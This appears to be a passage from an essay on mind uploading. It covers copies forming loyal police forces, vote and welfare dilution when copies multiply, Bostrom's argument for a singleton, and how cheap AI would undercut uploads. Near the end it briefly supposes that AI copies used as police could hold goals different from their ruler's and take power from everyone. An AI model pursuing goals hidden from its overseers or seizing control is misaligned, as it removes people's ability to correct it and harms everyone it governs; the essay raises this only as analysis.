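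Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that copies doing different jobs would grow apart as they adapted to them, and that it might be impossible to merge what they had learned back into one mind. A group that kept deleting its members to stop them growing apart would innovate less. He also argued that evolution has already made people fairly good at working in loyal teams, so making them much more loyal would probably weaken some other ability, such as mental agility. Contracts and property rights already provide most of the benefits of cooperation without requiring people to share values. He therefore expected copying to produce somewhat larger organisations, but no group that ran the world.

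Overcoming Bias makes a strong case about companies, which have to keep inventing things, but it is less reassuring about police forces. A guard doesn't need to be very innovative to keep people out of a building, so a dictator might gladly accept guards who are less mentally agile if they are more obedient. The dictator also doesn't need a world-spanning group to rule one country.

Copies might rebel as well. In 1994 Hanson noted that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and he guessed that a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different. Some families might be very loyal while others fought constantly. But rulers would choose whom to copy, and they would avoid quarrelsome people. The copies' shared weaknesses may be a better safeguard. An argument or a trick that turned one guard against the ruler would probably turn them all, a risk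 that a ruler with varied officials avoids.

### Votes and incomes

Copying would also undermine elections if each copy could vote. In a town of 1,000 voters, a woman who made 1,000 copies of herself would, together with her copies, hold 1,001 of the 2,000 votes. Hanson said only that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification, and that large families of copies could easily find candidates to represent them.

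The obvious alternative is to give each original person one vote, which all her copies would share. This would stop anyone from winning an election by copying herself. But 10,000 copies who had lived separately for decades, and who might disagree with one another about most things, would then have less say than two of their human neighbours. Hanson warned that sharply segregated groups tend to revolt, and these copies would have good reason to, since each would have only a ten-thousandth of a vote.

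A parliament could compromise by having two chambers, with a majority in both required to pass a law. One could represent minds in proportion to their number, and the other could give each original person and their copies a single vote between them. The US Congress has a similar arrangement, since Wyoming has as many senators as California. Neither the copies nor the humans could then pass laws against the other, although the chambers might often be deadlocked. An eighteen-year wait before a new copy could vote would also help, but a family prepared to wait would still gain the extra votes eventually.

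Welfare payments have the same problem. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that a government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy themselves freely would quickly go bankrupt. Suppose a fund pays 1,000 uploads $1,000 a month each. If their number doubled every week, there would be about a million of them after ten weeks, and the same money would give each less than a dollar a month. The government could instead pay a fixed amount to each upload's line of descent, so that anyone who made copies had to share her income with them.

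Governments could also limit copying directly. Hanson doubted that this would work, because people might copy themselves in secret or move to a country that allowed it. Whether they could keep it secret depends heavily on how much computing a mind needs. Inspectors could find a mind that took up most of a supercomputer about as easily as a large AI training run, but they would have little chance of finding one that ran on a desktop computer.

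He also argued that delaying the first uploads would increase inequality, since later hardware would be cheaper and the first few people could make far more copies before anyone else caught up. That is a reason against delaying the technology, but not against limiting the number of copies once it exists. It also suggests writing the rules early, because once a large family of copies has the vote, it can vote against any limit.

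### Competition among people who start equal

A cap on votes or copies could stop one family from overwhelming everyone else, but Bostrom describes a slower danger that could arise even if everyone started out equal. People who do nothing but work could gradually outcompete those who make time for friends, music and games. Everyone stays conscious in this scenario, unlike in another of his, where people hand over all their thinking to unconscious programs.

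Suppose two groups of uploads begin with equal wealth. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 10 per cent in each period, while the other spends a little on enjoying life and grows by 9 per cent. After 100 periods the first group is about 2.5 times as rich as the second, and after 500 it is about 96 times as rich. Those 500 periods would take five centuries if each lasted a year, but less than ten years if uploads lived and copied so fast that each lasted a week. By then the second group is much richer than it was, but it owns only 1 per cent of their combined wealth and could hardly stop the first group from doing what it liked. Bostrom doubts that the first group would respect the second's property forever.

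He doesn't think people could prevent relentless workers from appearing, because some people alive today would already be willing to copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He would rather change which minds succeed, for example by taxing the outsourcing of thought and subsidising minds that keep human interests. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, and the same competition would continue between countries. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. It might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a dictatorship or even a moral code with some means of enforcement.

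This conclusion is awkward for anyone who wants power to stay distributed. If Bostrom is right, a world of independent competitors might slowly lose the things that made independence worth having, and preventing this would take a central authority of the kind Buterin most fears. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good reason to be confident that competition will turn out well, which seems right.

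The stronger conclusion, that only a singleton would be enough, depends on small differences in efficiency lasting for a very long time. Rest and friendship may make people more productive, in which case competition would preserve some of both. Wealth can also include things that don't grow, such as land, and an owner who refuses to sell keeps her share however hard her neighbours work. Countries with long holidays and high taxes have survived for generations beside countries with neither. Bostrom would answer that property rights may fail and that nobody yet owns the resources of space. Uploads would also have much less time to notice the problem than countries do. Still, an agreement among the few largest economies might be enough for a long while, without a single power over everyone.

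### If AI comes first

These arguments about uploads mostly assume that people will still be worth employing when uploads arrive. In his talk *The Age of Em*, Hanson said he had asked experienced AI researchers how far their field had moved towards human-level ability in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, human-level AI would be two to four centuries away.

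As of 2026, that forecast looks badly wrong. AI can already finish some week-long tasks alone, while the largest brain mapped so far is a fly's. Shulman cited a 2008 roadmap that suggested human emulation might be feasible by the middle of the century, and AI seems very likely to do most jobs long before then.

That would prevent the lawyer's copying business from starting. If an AI could do her work for 50 cents an hour and its owners competed freely, they would run more copies until the wage fell to 50 cents, which happens at 40,000 copies. No upload who cost $1 an hour to run could compete. If a single company owned the only such AI, it would profit most by running 10,000 copies at $1 an hour, a price just low enough to keep uploads out of the market. Its profit would be $5,000 an hour. There would be no original lawyer to claim a share, and no copies who could vote or bargain for one.

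AI therefore makes uploads less important to the economy without removing the dangers of copying. A government could fill its police force with copies of one AI model and wouldn't have to find a person willing to accept deletion. But it would know less about the model's motives than about those of a human it had watched for years. If the model's goals differed from the ruler's, the ruler might lose power along with everyone else.

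AI might also finish the research needed for emulation, and people could then upload themselves for reasons other than work. An upload might think fast enough to keep up with AI, but she would arrive in a world where AI systems or their owners already controlled most of the computers. She would depend on them for a computer to run on and would have little to offer in return.
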